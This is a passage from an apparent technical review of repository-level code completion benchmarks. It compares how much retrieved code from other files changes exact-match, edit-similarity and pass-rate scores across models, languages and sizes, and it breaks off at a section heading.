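Zhang and colleagues had used the same idea for RepoCoder, under the name "oracle", to estimate how much better a search could get. The estimate is useful, but it is not a strict upper limit. On RepoEval's function bodies, GPT-3.5-Turbo passed the tests for 42.63% of items both with the oracle search and after RepoCoder's second round, which had no access to the answers. In two of the six repositories, the second round did better than the oracle. A query that contains the right answer finds text that looks like the answer, which is not always the text that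 helps the model most. For instance, the model may need the definition of a method, which may look nothing like a line that calls it.

The released data include the retrieved snippets, so anyone can rerun the same comparison. *SynthCoder* uses them as supplied. Wu and colleagues were studying how to cut files into chunks, and the supplied snippets did not match their chunk boundaries, so they searched every repository again with their own software. Both approaches are legitimate, but they produce different "retrieval" scores on the same benchmark.

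### RepoBench and lines of different kinds

Nearly every item in CrossCodeEval needs code from another file, so the benchmark can't show whether adding such code makes completions worse on lines that don't need it. A tool that put five irrelevant snippets into every prompt might look harmless on CrossCodeEval but often annoy people in an editor. Liu and colleagues designed RepoBench to include both lines that need other files and lines that don't.

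They took Python and Java repositories created between February and August 2023 (1,075 and 594 of them) for testing, with a larger set of older repositories for optional training. A parser reads each file's import statements, finds the code they refer to in other files, and marks every line that uses it. Liu and colleagues then sort the items into three settings:

- In the first-use setting, the missing line is the first in the file to use something from another file, so no earlier line shows how to use it.
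- In the later-use setting, the file has already used it at least once, and the model may be able to copy the pattern.
- In the in-file setting, the missing line uses nothing from other files. It serves as a check that the added code does no harm.

RepoBench defines a first use more strictly than CrossCodeEval, because its rule applies to the imported module and not only to the name of one method. The `store_by_text` line would not count as a first use in RepoBench, since the file had already created an `EntitySessionStorage` object.

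Half of the items in the completion test are first uses, about 21% are later uses and about 29% need no other file. Liu and colleagues deliberately gave first uses the largest share. Because these proportions are known, a reader can reweight the three scores to match whatever mix seems realistic.

Liu and colleagues also tested different prompts on 5,000 training items per setting and found that the in-file baseline depends heavily on what the prompt contains. When Codex saw only the 30 lines before the gap, it completed 7.30% of first uses in Python exactly, against 36.28% of later uses. Most files are longer than 30 lines, so this prompt usually cuts off the import statements at the top. Restoring them raised the first-use score to 22.28%, and adding code from other files raised it to 28.38%. More than two thirds of the total gain came from lines in the current file, but comparing only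 the shortest and fullest prompts would attribute all of it to other files. RepoBench's standard prompt includes the import statements for this reason.

The benchmark also separates the parts of a completion tool, so that a poor result can be traced to its cause. It has three tasks:

- The retrieval task supplies a set of candidate snippets, all taken from the file's imports, and the system must find the one that defines what the next line uses. The easy version has 5 to 9 candidates and the hard version has at least 10.
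- The completion task removes the need to search. The prompt already contains the imported code along with the import statements and the preceding lines, and the model only has to write the next line.
- The pipeline task combines the two. The system must choose among at least 10 candidates and then write the line. Here the candidates are too long to fit, averaging about 44,000 tokens for Python and 139,000 for Java, while Liu and colleagues allowed prompts of 6,400.

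The in-file comparison in the pipeline task is stricter than the one in CrossCodeEval. The in-file system can use all 6,400 tokens for the current file, while the system with retrieval reserves 1,600 for the current file and fills the rest with snippets. A gain from retrieval therefore means that code from other files helped more than additional code from the same file.

One weakness of RepoBench is that it takes candidate snippets only from files that the current file imports, because the definitions are there. Zhang and colleagues examined the cases in RepoEval where retrieved code had turned a wrong answer into a right one. Only about 4% of the snippets for line items, and 8% for function calls, came from an imported file, while more than 80% came from files that import at least one of the same things as the current file. Those files contain examples of how to call the method, though they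 don't define it. The figures suggest that a test limited to imported files misses much of what a practical tool would use. They don't establish that definitions are useless, since a search for similar text naturally finds similar calls, and not every snippet in a successful prompt contributed to the success.

### Later variations

Researchers still use these designs, with changes. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* takes 32,000 examples from RepoBench and makes the first-use setting stricter by also excluding any file that contains a similar call the model could imitate. *Impact-driven Context Filtering For Cross-file Code Completion* (2025) uses CrossCodeLongEval, which draws on the repositories of CrossCodeEval but removes larger chunks or whole functions.

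*MHRC-Bench* (2026) extends the approach to hardware description languages. It reports an average of more than one link to other files per item in every language it covers. This average does not mean that every item needs another file, and counting links is a weaker check than CrossCodeEval's attempt to establish that the current file is not enough. *MHRC-Bench* also takes its training and test items from separate repositories, because a model trained on one file of a project could otherwise recognise names from the project's other files.

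## How much do scores change, and does it depend on the programming language?

Ding and colleagues ran ten models on CrossCodeEval with the three prompts. Retrieved code raised exact match for every model in every language (40 comparisons). The models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are mostly of historical interest, but the change within one model still matters. The table gives exact match, in percent, for three of the ten models.

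| Model | Prompt | Python | Java | TypeScript | C# |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-15.5B | Current file only | 8.82 | 9.96 | 6.35 | 4.47 |
| | With retrieval | 15.72 | 17.48 | 8.31 | 13.57 |
| | Retrieval with reference | 21.01 | 19.92 | 11.02 | 20.08 |
| CodeGen2.5-7B | Current file only | 7.73 | 10.43 | 7.81 | 4.36 |
| | With retrieval | 14.52 | 16.88 | 12.57 | 13.01 |
| | Retrieval with reference | 19.17 | 20.20 | 15.35 | 17.87 |
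| GPT-3.5-turbo | Current file only | 4.88 | 12.30 | 6.38 | 3.56 |
| | With retrieval | 10.77 | 19.12 | 10.94 | 11.82 |
| | Retrieval with reference | 15.72 | 22.72 | 14.15 | 17.65 |

Even at the highest score in the table, 22.72%, more than three in four lines were wrong. The way the software picks its output makes little difference. When Ding and colleagues repeated the test by drawing five candidates per item and keeping the most probable, none of StarCoder's scores changed by more than 0.7 points.

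### Points and ratios

Retrieval raised StarCoder's score by 6.9 points in Python, 7.5 in Java, 2.0 in TypeScript and 9.1 in C#. This made its score 1.8 times as high in Python and Java, 1.3 times in TypeScript and 3.0 times in C#. Ding and colleagues report that retrieval made StarCoder up to 3.0 times as accurate, and up to 4.5 times when the query included the reference. Both maximums come from C#, where the model scored lowest without retrieval.

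StarCoder completed 161 more lines correctly in each language, going from about 79 to 240 in C# and from 213 to 374 in Java. That is 3.0 times as many in C# but 1.8 times as many in Java, mostly because StarCoder got fewer C# lines right from the current file alone. C# also has fewer items (1,768 against 2,139), so its gain in percentage points is somewhat larger.

A ratio is meaningless when the starting score is near zero. StarCoderBase-1B went from 0.19% to 8.18% in Python, an unremarkable gain of 8.0 points. This is a 43-fold increase only because the benchmark's filter had removed the easy lines, which lowered the starting score.

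Small differences between languages may also be due to chance. In Java, retrieval fixed 328 of StarCoder's lines and broke 167, so the standard error of its gain is about one point if the lines are independent. Lines from the same project are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. StarCoder gained 1.6 points more in C# than in Java, which on its own is weak evidence that retrieval helps more in C#, although the other two models in the table also gained most in C#.

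### A higher exact match with a lower edit similarity

Retrieval generally improves scores, but TypeScript is the exception. StarCoder's exact match on TypeScript rose from 6.35% to 8.31% with retrieval, but its edit similarity fell from 51.22% to 44.87%.

Both can happen because an exact match counts as 100% in the edit-similarity average. Retrieval gave StarCoder a few more exact matches, but the average similarity of its other completions to what the developer wrote fell from about 48% to about 40%. A programmer who accepts only perfect suggestions would prefer the prompt with retrieval, but one who often corrects suggestions by hand might not.

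The cause seems to lie in the StarCoder family. All four of its models lost 2 to 6 points of edit similarity in TypeScript, while the other six models gained on the same items. Searching with embeddings from UniXcoder or OpenAI's ada model instead of BM25 did not help, as StarCoder's edit similarity was still about 45%. Outputs that are empty or far too long would produce this pattern, since both score close to zero, but that is a guess.

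### Smaller relative gains on RepoBench

In RepoBench, Liu and colleagues tested Codex on the pipeline task with several ways of filling the prompt. "Defining snippet only" means they gave Codex the snippet that defines what the missing line uses. The figures are exact match percentages. The retrieval row uses UniXcoder and places the best match last, next to the code being completed.

| Prompt | Python, first use | Python, later use | Python, no other file needed | Java, first use | Java, later use | Java, no other file needed |
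|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current file only | 26.75 | 37.60 | 40.79 | 30.73 | 41.44 | 56.18 |
| Random snippets | 28.06 | 38.75 | 41.16 | 31.34 | 42.08 | 55.94 |
| Defining snippet only | 30.59 | 40.65 | 41.10 | 32.48 | 43.51 | 55.91 |
| Retrieved snippets | 32.12 | 40.59 | 43.07 | 32.69 | 43.08 | 56.57 |

On first uses in RepoBench, retrieval raised Codex's exact match by 5.4 points in Python and 2.0 points in Java. The Python gain is close to the 5.9 to 6.9 points that the three models in the earlier table gained in Python. The ratio is much lower than on CrossCodeEval, however, because Codex's Python score with retrieval is only 1.2 times its in-file score. Retrieval also corrected about the same net share of wrong lines, 7.3% for Codex on RepoBench and 7.6% for StarCoder on CrossCodeEval. The Java gain is much smaller on RepoBench than on CrossCodeEval.

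The ratios differ mainly because Codex already completed more than a quarter of the first-use lines without any help. It could do so because RepoBench, unlike CrossCodeEval, doesn't filter out lines that a small model can guess, and a first-use line that merely creates an object from an imported class may contain little that the import statement doesn't already suggest. The models differ too, so comparing the benchmarks can't isolate the effect of the items.

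The stricter in-file baseline, which gives Codex up to four times as much of the current file, is a less likely explanation. On lines that need no other file, the "defining snippet only" prompt contained no snippet, just the shorter piece of the current file. Codex scored 41.10% in Python with that prompt and 40.79% with the longer piece, so the additional text did not raise its score, at least on those lines.

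Random snippets gave Codex 1.3 of the 5.4 points it gained on Python first uses. Liu and colleagues ran this condition only once because their access to Codex was limited, and they call the result indicative. But the run covered 10,867 lines, so it is probably more reliable than a single run sounds. The snippets were drawn at random from code that the file imports, and an average Python prompt had room for roughly a tenth of that code, so they would sometimes include the definition. Even when they didn't, they may have shown the project's naming habits.

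Retrieval also raised accuracy by 2.3 points on Python lines that need no other file, although the mixture formula treats accuracy on those lines as fixed. So the 5.4-point gain on first uses can't all be attributed to supplying missing definitions. Some of it probably comes from seeing similar code, which helps with any line.

### Eighteen languages

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *M2RC-Eval*, a different team from RepoBench's, extended the comparison to 18 languages, with 500 test items in each. They parse each file into a syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of the code nest inside one another, and remove the code at a randomly chosen point in the tree. The retrieval prompt adds similar ten-line chunks to the current file until it reaches 4,096 tokens. The averages over all languages are:

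| Model | Exact match, current file only | Exact match, with retrieval | Edit similarity, current file only | Edit similarity, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama-7B | 19.4 | 20.2 | 50.3 | 46.1 |
| StarCoder-7B | 21.0 | 24.1 | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeekCoder-6.7B | 22.6 | 25.1 | 54.7 | 51.7 |

Whether retrieval helped on this benchmark depends on the measure. Exact match rose by 0.8 to 3.1 points, well below most of the gains on CrossCodeEval, while edit similarity fell for all three models. That combination was an exception on CrossCodeEval. CodeBLEU rose, for example from 48.7 to 50.9 for StarCoder-7B on average over ten languages. This measure also takes the syntax and meaning of the code into account.

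The small gains are not surprising, because the items come from random points in a syntax tree, which often have nothing to do with other files. Liu, Deng and colleagues show one Python item whose answer is `parser.entity['Ouml'] = 'O'`, in a run of nearly identical lines. Another file has the same line, so a search can find the answer word for word, which the CrossCodeEval filters would not allow. The team did remove items that DeepSeekCoder-1.3B could complete from the current file alone. They also count how many other files each test file refers to, but that doesn't establish that the missing code depends on any of them. We don't know q in the mixture formula for this benchmark, but it is probably far lower than in CrossCodeEval.

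Training helped much more than retrieval. Fine-tuning StarCoder-7B (training it further) on up to 50,000 files per language raised its exact-match score from 24.1% to 44.5% when it was given retrieved code. The main results don't include the fine-tuned model without retrieved code, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better use of other files. Some of it was clearly more basic, because the share of completions that parse as valid code also rose, from 83.9% to 96.9%.

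The paper's scores for individual languages look unreliable. For DeepSeekCoder, exact match and edit similarity are identical with and without retrieval in seven of the 18 languages, including Python, Go and Rust. Adding several thousand tokens to a prompt is unlikely to leave both scores unchanged to one decimal place that often. Code Llama's Python scores without retrieval (24.6 and 54.2) are also the same as StarCoder's with retrieval. These look like copying errors, and they matter for the conclusions. Code Llama's 18 language scores average 21.1% without retrieval and 20.6% with it, a small loss, whereas the published averages show a small gain.

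Liu, Deng and colleagues also group the languages by programming style. StarCoder-7B gained 4.5 points in procedural languages and 2.9 in object-oriented ones, and lost 0.3 in functional ones. With 500 items per language, a score near 22% has a standard error of almost two points, not counting any copying errors, so I would conclude little from this ranking except that no group gained more than five points.

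### A language with little training data

Pharo is a descendant of the language Smalltalk and has about 2,000 public repositories on GitHub, compared with about 26 million for Python. Kier, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language*, built a completion test from changes that developers had made in 22 Pharo projects. They hid between 3 and 10 tokens of newly added code in a method and asked models to fill the gap, for 2,185 tasks. Each task has four versions:

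- The prompt contains only the method with the gap.
- It also contains the signatures of the other methods in the class, without their bodies.
- It contains the signatures for every class in the package, which is a group of related classes.
- It contains the full text of the other methods that the developer changed in the same commit (a saved set of changes).

As a control, they ran a fifth version with the same number of methods as the previous version, picked at random from the repository. They scored the completions with ChrF, which measures how many short runs of characters a completion shares with the developer's code, on a scale from 0 to 100. The first model in the table has seven billion parameters, and they had trained it further on Pharo.

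| Added context | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, trained on Pharo | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.05 | 52.52 | 70.98 |
| Class signatures | 63.90 | 57.37 | 70.98 |
| Package signatures | 66.30 | 61.12 | 75.17 |
| Random methods | 65.66 | 62.70 | 75.17 |
| Methods from the same commit | 75.96 | 69.36 | 83.02 |

Methods from the same commit raised the scores by between 12 and 17 points. The signatures did much less, although a signature is exactly what was missing in the `CaseConverter` case. Random methods beat signatures in 37 of 48 comparisons across all the models and both of the study's measures. As on RepoBench, code that nobody had selected for relevance accounted for a fair part of the gain. For the Pharo-trained model it was 5.6 points of 15.9. (Two of Claude's scores repeat exactly in neighbouring rows, and they do so on the second measure too, so the rows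 for class signatures and random methods are doubtful for that model.)

These gains can't be compared directly with those from CrossCodeEval, because ChrF gives partial credit and "no context" here means something narrower than a file. About half of all Pharo methods have three lines or fewer, so the model sometimes had almost no code to work from. Pharo's storage format keeps a class and its methods in one file, so some of the added code would count as in-file context in other benchmarks. A commit's other methods may also include code that the developer wrote after the missing piece, since Kier and colleagues note that they don't know the order of the changes.

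### Which explanations have researchers tested?

Poor retrieval has the most direct evidence as an explanation for Java's small gain in the pipeline, but it can't be the main reason. Retrieval is harder in Java on RepoBench: in the hard version of the task, UniXcoder put the defining snippet at the top of its ranking for 17.7% of first uses in Python and 10.8% in Java, where guessing would give about 6%. But even when Liu and colleagues gave Codex the defining snippet, it gained only 1.8 points on Java first uses, compared with 3.8 points in Python.

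On CrossCodeEval, Ding and colleagues compared BM25 with the two embedding models. The choice of search method changed StarCoder's C# score by up to 3.5 points (from 11.93% with UniXcoder to 15.39% with ada) and its TypeScript score by less than 0.6. Although this changed the size of the gap between languages, with all three methods both StarCoder and CodeGen2.5 improved most over the current file alone in C# and least in TypeScript.

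There is good evidence that the choice of items matters, because gains in RepoBench differ by type of line within a single language. In Python they were 5.4 points for first uses, 3.0 for later uses and 2.3 for lines that need no other file. Researchers have not tested how much of the difference between languages comes from the items, but it could be a lot. C# prompts in CrossCodeEval average 584 tokens, against 939 or more in the other languages, partly because Ding and colleagues accepted shorter C# files. With less text from the current file, a model would start from a lower score and have more room to gain. In RepoBench's pipeline task, Liu and colleagues required at least 12,000 tokens of context for Python items and 24,000 for Java. Dividing the average length by the average number of candidates gives about 1,800 tokens per Python snippet and 5,400 per Java snippet, but the prompt had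 room for only about 4,800 tokens of snippets, so many Java classes may not have fitted.

Liu and colleagues suggest that Python is easier to search because its syntax is simpler and less verbose, and because Java relies heavily on classes, but they don't test this explanation. Differences in typing alone don't explain the CrossCodeEval results. Java, TypeScript and C# require programmers to declare what kind of value a variable holds or let the compiler work it out, while Python doesn't. Yet C# and TypeScript have the largest and smallest gains, with Python between them.

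Training data is harder to rule out as a reason the gains vary by language. On CrossCodeEval, the older CodeGen-16.1B gained 5.6 points in Python and only 3.7 in C#, the reverse of StarCoder's order. Both models were tested on the same items with the same search method, so the difference must come from the models, which differ in training data but also in other ways.

The Pharo study comes closest to testing this experimentally. Kier and colleagues compared five small models before and after extra training on Pharo, using the same tasks. Adding methods from the same commit to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score by 7.7 ChrF points before the training and 15.9 after it, and the gain also grew for the other four models. The training examples were single methods, so they did not teach the models to use code from elsewhere in a project. Learning the language seems to have helped the models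 use the context better. The original models also tended to keep generating past the end of the gap, which lowers ChrF whatever the prompt contains. Kier and colleagues report that trimming the extra text narrows the difference between the original and trained models.

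## Do larger and newer models gain less from seeing other files?

A larger or newer model could gain either less or more from other files. It has learned more about how programmers name things, so it should guess better from the current file alone, which would shrink the gain. It should also make better use of a definition in its prompt, which would increase the gain. In the mixture formula the shortfall is q(u − g), where u is the accuracy with the other files' code and g is the accuracy of guessing without it, so the result depends on which of the two improves more.

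Guessing can only improve so far, because training on other projects doesn't reveal the names used in a new private one.

### CrossCodeEval's results by size

Ding and colleagues tested two model families in four sizes each. The table gives exact match, in percent, on the 2,665 Python items.

| Model | Parameters | Current file only | With retrieval | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
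| CodeGen | 350 million | 2.70 | 6.98 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| CodeGen | 2.7 billion | 4.92 | 9.64 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| CodeGen | 6.1 billion | 5.40 | 10.58 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| CodeGen | 16.1 billion | 6.87 | 12.46 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| StarCoderBase | 1 billion | 0.19 | 8.18 | 8.0 | 43 |
| StarCoderBase | 3 billion | 4.77 | 11.74 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| StarCoderBase | 7 billion | 6.75 | 13.28 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| StarCoder | 15.5 billion | 8.82 | 15.72 | 6.9 | 1.8 |

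As CodeGen models got larger, retrieval added more points to their scores, but the ratio of the score with retrieval to the in-file score fell. From the smallest model to the largest, the in-file score rose 2.5-fold, or 4.2 points. The score with retrieval started higher and rose only 1.8-fold, but that was 5.5 points. A reader could therefore conclude from the ratios that larger models need other files less, or from the points that they need them more. As in the comparison of languages, counting lines is clearer. Retrieval gave the smallest model 114 more correct lines and the largest 149 more.

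The largest CodeGen model gained only 1.3 points more from seeing other files than the smallest did, and the standard error of that difference is about one point. The largest model also gained more than the smallest in Java, TypeScript and C#, which makes the evidence that the gain grows with size a little stronger. In the StarCoder family, the gain stayed between 6.5 and 7.0 points from 3 billion parameters upward. Neither family shows much sign that the gain shrinks with size, at least up to 16 billion parameters.

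With retrieved code, the smallest CodeGen model completed 186 Python lines. The largest, which has 46 times as many parameters, completed 183 without it, which is effectively a tie. The small model with retrieved code also tied with the large one in Java, did better in C# (3.28% against 1.81%), and did worse in TypeScript (4.02% against 4.50%). On items chosen because they need other files, up to 512 tokens of retrieved code helped about as much as a 46-fold increase in size.

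Larger models were also somewhat less likely to get a line wrong after the prompt changed if they had completed it correctly before. Adding retrieved code turned 94% of the smallest CodeGen model's correct Python lines into wrong ones, compared with 89% for the largest CodeGen model and 82% for StarCoder.

Ding and colleagues describe the scores as following a power law, meaning that each doubling of a model's size multiplies its score by a fixed factor. Judging by the smallest and largest CodeGen models, that factor is about 1.18 with the current file alone and 1.11 with retrieval. The two scores would eventually meet if both trends continued, but four models that all score below 13% are too little evidence to extend the trends that far. Some lines also can't be guessed from the current file, so the in-file score would have to level off first.

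### How much the filter distorts the StarCoder results

The benchmark excludes lines that StarCoderBase-1B completed exactly from the current file alone. That model therefore completed only 5 of the remaining Python lines from the current file, and those may come from small differences between the filtering and evaluation runs. CodeGen-350M, with about a third as many parameters, completed 72. These counts understate the 1B model's ability, because the filter acted only on exact matches. On edit similarity, it scores 54.8 from the current file, between CodeGen-350M at 52.9 and CodeGen-2.7B at 55.8.

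The filter also inflates the model's gain of 8.0 points. If the filter deleted 5% of the items, which is consistent with the published figure of less than 10%, the model would have scored about 5.2% on the unfiltered items from the current file alone. With retrieval, it would have scored between 7.8% and 12.8%, depending on how many of the deleted items it still got right with the longer prompt, so the gain would be between 2.6 and 7.6 points.

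If the filter affects the other StarCoder models more the closer they are in size to the 1B model, it would inflate the smaller models' gains most and could hide an increase in gains with model size. The CodeGen models are safer evidence because they come from a different developer.

### RepoEval, with the code after the cursor

RepoEval's randomly chosen lines are closer to ordinary editing than CrossCodeEval's. In *REPOFORMER*, Wu, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), a different team from the chunking study's, tested StarCoder models on RepoEval. Their prompts always included the code on both sides of the gap. They compared adding nothing else with always adding code from other files, chosen by Jaccard similarity. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for lines and function calls, and the percentage of function bodies that passed the unit tests.

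| Model | Lines, no retrieval | Lines, with retrieval | Calls, no retrieval | Calls, with retrieval | Functions, no retrieval | Functions, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-1B | 43.44 | 51.19 | 37.81 | 43.94 | 22.20 | 25.71 |
| StarCoderBase-3B | 49.00 | 56.69 | 40.44 | 47.00 | 24.84 | 29.67 |
| StarCoderBase-7B | 51.88 | 59.44 | 43.31 | 49.56 | 25.49 | 31.43 |
| StarCoder-16B | 55.25 | 61.25 | 44.50 | 51.12 | 34.73 | 42.86 |

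How the gain from seeing other files changes with model size depends on what the model has to write. On lines, the gain was about 7.7 points for the three smaller models and 6.0 for the largest. On function calls, it stayed between 6.1 and 6.6 points. On whole functions, it rose with each increase in model size, from 3.5 points to 8.1.

StarCoder-16B may have gained less on line completion for reasons other than its size. Unlike the other three models, it had extra training on Python, the language of the test. It may also have memorised some of the answers, because RepoEval's repositories were in its training data. Either would raise its score without retrieval. The drop in gain is also small, only about 25 of 1,600 lines.

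The larger gains for larger models on functions fit the earlier point that added code fixes an answer only when missing information was the only obstacle left. A small model given the right definition may still make a mistake in the function's logic, while a larger one is more likely to get everything else right. But the test set has only 455 functions, and the gains amount to 16 functions for the smallest model and 37 for the largest. The extra Python training may also have contributed here.

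Retrieved code did not always make up for a model's smaller size. In line completion, the 3B model with retrieved code did slightly better than the 16B model without it (56.69% against 55.25%). But in function completion, even the 7B model with retrieved code did worse than the 16B model without it.

### Do in-file scores put models in the wrong order?

People often use benchmarks to choose between models, and an underestimate does little harm there if it affects every model equally. On CrossCodeEval, StarCoder and GPT-3.5-turbo kept the same order in every language when Ding and colleagues added retrieved code. StarCoder was ahead in Python and C#, and GPT-3.5-turbo in Java and TypeScript. But the margins changed. With retrieval, GPT-3.5-turbo's lead grew from one line to 88 lines in TypeScript and shrank from 2.3 points to 1.6 in Java.

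The ten models form 45 pairs, and retrieval reversed the order in seven of them on the Python items. One reversal, StarCoderBase-1B against CodeGen-350M, is an effect of the filter. In the other six pairs, the models were less than 0.7 points apart on the current file alone, so their in-file order was close to random. For example, StarCoderBase-3B was 0.6 points behind CodeGen-6.1B with only the current file and 1.2 points ahead with retrieval.

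The in-file ranking of these ten models was therefore mostly right, but it couldn't separate models with similar scores. However, an in-file test is most likely to rank a model too low if the model was specially trained to use other files, and none of these ten were.

### A model trained to use other files

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained such a model in *Aligning LLMs to Fully Utilize the Cross-file Context in Repository-level Code Completion*. They argue that ordinary training teaches a model to rely on nearby text, because the last few lines usually predict the next token best, but in a repository the useful code may be thousands of tokens away. In one of their examples, the developer computes a hash value by calling `_hash_naive`, a function defined in another file. Two 7B models had that definition in their prompts but wrote their own arithmetic instead of calling the function.

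To build aiXcoder-7B-v2, the researchers started from aiXcoder-7B, a code model from the company aiXcoder, and collected 120,000 training examples from 2,000 repositories in Python, Java, C++ and Go. In every example, the missing code either calls a function from another file or resembles code in another file, and the prompt contains the other files' code, about 12,000 tokens on average. They first trained the model to reproduce the developer's code. Then they had it generate wrong completions and trained it to prefer the developer's version to its own.

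With retrieved code in the prompt, the new model beat the old one on CrossCodeEval by 8.9 to 9.6 points of exact match in all four languages, including TypeScript and C#, which were not in the training data. In Python, exact match rose from 31.22% to 40.52%. As a control, Li and colleagues gave aiXcoder-7B the same amount of additional ordinary training, which raised its scores by at most about one point, so most of the gain came from the special training.

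It is less clear that the improvement came from better use of other files. When Li and colleagues removed the other files from their own test set, they got these exact-match scores, in percent:

| Model | Current file only | With other files | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| aiXcoder-7B | 46.1 | 60.4 | 14.3 |
| aiXcoder-7B-v2 | 53.1 | 68.0 | 14.9 |

The training improved both scores by about seven points, so the gain from other files hardly changed. The new model also did better on HumanEval, whose problems have no other files (51.8% against 43.2%), so much of what it learned must be more general, perhaps including when to stop writing. On a more favourable measure, other files corrected a net 27% of the old model's wrong answers and 32% of the new model's, so the new model may be somewhat better at using them. Li and colleagues report that the new model picked the right function name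 in 94.4% of Python calls, up from 83.4%, but they didn't repeat that test without the other files.

An in-file test would therefore have detected most of this model's improvement, even though its designers were trying to improve something that such a test can't measure.

*Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* independently tests aiXcoder-7B-v2 on RepoBench with other files in the prompt. The model completed 33.07% of Java lines and 23.20% of Python lines exactly, more than Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (26.80% and 19.97%) but fewer than Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (35.07% and 29.40%). Special training therefore did not fully make up for size in this test.

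The same paper counts the completions that became right or wrong when the model was shown other files. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the net gain was 173 of 3,000 lines in Java (5.8 points) and 87 of 3,000 in Python (2.9 points). A third of the test items need no other file. After training with the paper's own method, the reported net gains are 643 and 566 lines. Subtracting each gain from the number of lines completed correctly with other files gives the same in-file count before and after training, 631 in Java and 512 in Python. The paper must therefore have compared the trained model with other files against the untrained model without them, so the larger gains combine the effects of training and context.

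### Frontier models in 2026

*POLYCODEEVAL* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of this kind, covering 58 open-source repositories in Python, Java, Go, C++ and JavaScript. Its main measure is the share of tasks in which the completed code builds and passes all the associated tests. It has 2,324 function-level tasks. Yang and colleagues gave three models a prompt with the function's signature and a description of what it should do, then ran the same models with three methods that search the repository and add what they find to the prompt. RepoCoder, by Zhang and colleagues, searches in two rounds, HCP prunes the context it has collected, and AlignCoder uses a search model trained on Python and Java.

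| Model | Description only | RepoCoder | HCP | AlignCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.8 | 71.7 | 68.9 | 50.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.4 | 58.7 | 43.2 | 59.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 50.7 | 65.9 | 56.0 | 36.7 |

RepoCoder raised the models' scores by 15 to 23 points, so models far stronger than those of 2023 still depend heavily on the repository. No single number describes how much a model benefits from other files, because the change also varies with the method, from a gain of 23 points for GPT-5.4 with RepoCoder to a loss of 14 for DeepSeek with AlignCoder.

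Most of GPT-5.4's gain came from more of its functions building. The share that built rose from 63.5% to 85.4%, which would account for about 17 of the 23 points if built functions had kept passing all their tests at the old rate. Code often fails to build because of wrong names or types, so this fits the idea that the model lacked facts about the project. The results differ sharply by language, though. GPT-5.4 went from 33.3% to 65.4% in Java and from 42.5% to 42.1% in Python.

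These figures can't be read as gains from *other* files, because the description-only prompt also leaves out the other functions in the current file, and RepoCoder could have helped by supplying either kind of code. Yang and colleagues ran a separate experiment on related code, but that code is in the same file. They had the models write a whole file at once, then compared one function from it with the same function written on its own. On 1,891 shared tasks, the pass rate rose from 50.1% to 55.0% for GPT-5.4 and from 40.2% to 51.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

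A third experiment comes closer to measuring the value of the rest of the repository. Models wrote whole files, either from a prompt with a description and an outline of the file or as agents that could search and read the repository first. GPT-5.4 completed 55.3% of 150 files correctly from the prompt and 76.7% in OpenAI's Codex agent (a different product from the 2021 model of that name). Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't improve, with 57.3% from the prompt and 56.7% in the Claude Code agent. In 20 of the 150 tasks, Claude Code crashed, ran past the ten-minute limit or otherwise produced nothing to test, so its result partly reflects the agent software. Agents can also do more than read files, so GPT-5.4's gain isn't purely from context either.

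Few published studies run a current frontier model on the same items both with the current file alone and with other files added. *ReCUBE* (2026) tests GPT-5 and other models with the whole repository or an agent's tools, but never with the current file alone. *On the Effectiveness of Context Compression for Repository-Level Tasks* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes runs with and without the repository's code, but only for Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and on 200 items. *Beyond More Context* (Yusuf and Caumartin, 2025) reports a 16% improvement in Python over a prompt without added context, but it describes an entry to a contest on choosing context, so the result measures the method of choosing more than the model.

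The Pharo experiment by Kier and colleagues is one of the closest tests of this question, although its baseline is a single method, not a file. Adding methods from the same commit raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by fewer points than it raised the scores of the small Pharo-trained model and Qwen3-Coder-480B, but Claude started higher and had less room to improve. The added code closed 41% of the gap to a perfect score for Claude, 40% for the small model and 35% for Qwen3-Coder-480B.

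Memorisation could make the gain from seeing other files look smaller for newer models than it would be on a company's private code. Yang and colleagues warn that the repositories they used are public and may have been in the models' training data.

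## When does adding other files fail to help, or make completions worse?

Adding code from other files can raise a model's average score while leaving many answers unchanged and making some worse. In the REPOFORMER paper, Wu and colleagues ran each model on RepoEval's 455 functions with and without retrieved code and compared the test results for each function.

| Model | Pass rate without retrieval | Pass rate with retrieval | Functions that got better | Unchanged | Functions that got worse |
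|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-16B | 34.73 | 42.86 | 53 | 386 | 16 |
| StarCoderBase-1B | 22.20 | 25.71 | 32 | 407 | 16 |
| CodeGen-16B | 23.74 | 24.18 | 25 | 407 | 23 |

Retrieved code raised StarCoder-16B's pass rate by eight points but left 85% of its results as they were. The pass rates imply that 142 of its 386 unchanged functions passed both times and 244 failed both times. (The paper also lists a smaller CodeGen model, but its counts and pass rates disagree.)

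Wu and colleagues summarise their results more pessimistically, reporting that retrieval improved about 20% of items or fewer, left more than 60% unchanged and harmed up to 20%. The 20% harm figure comes from RepoEval's function calls, which they scored on a graded scale, so a completion could count as harmed if it moved a few characters further from the reference. On whole functions, which either pass their tests or fail, retrieval harmed 3.5% to 5%.

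### Why CrossCodeEval's losses look too high

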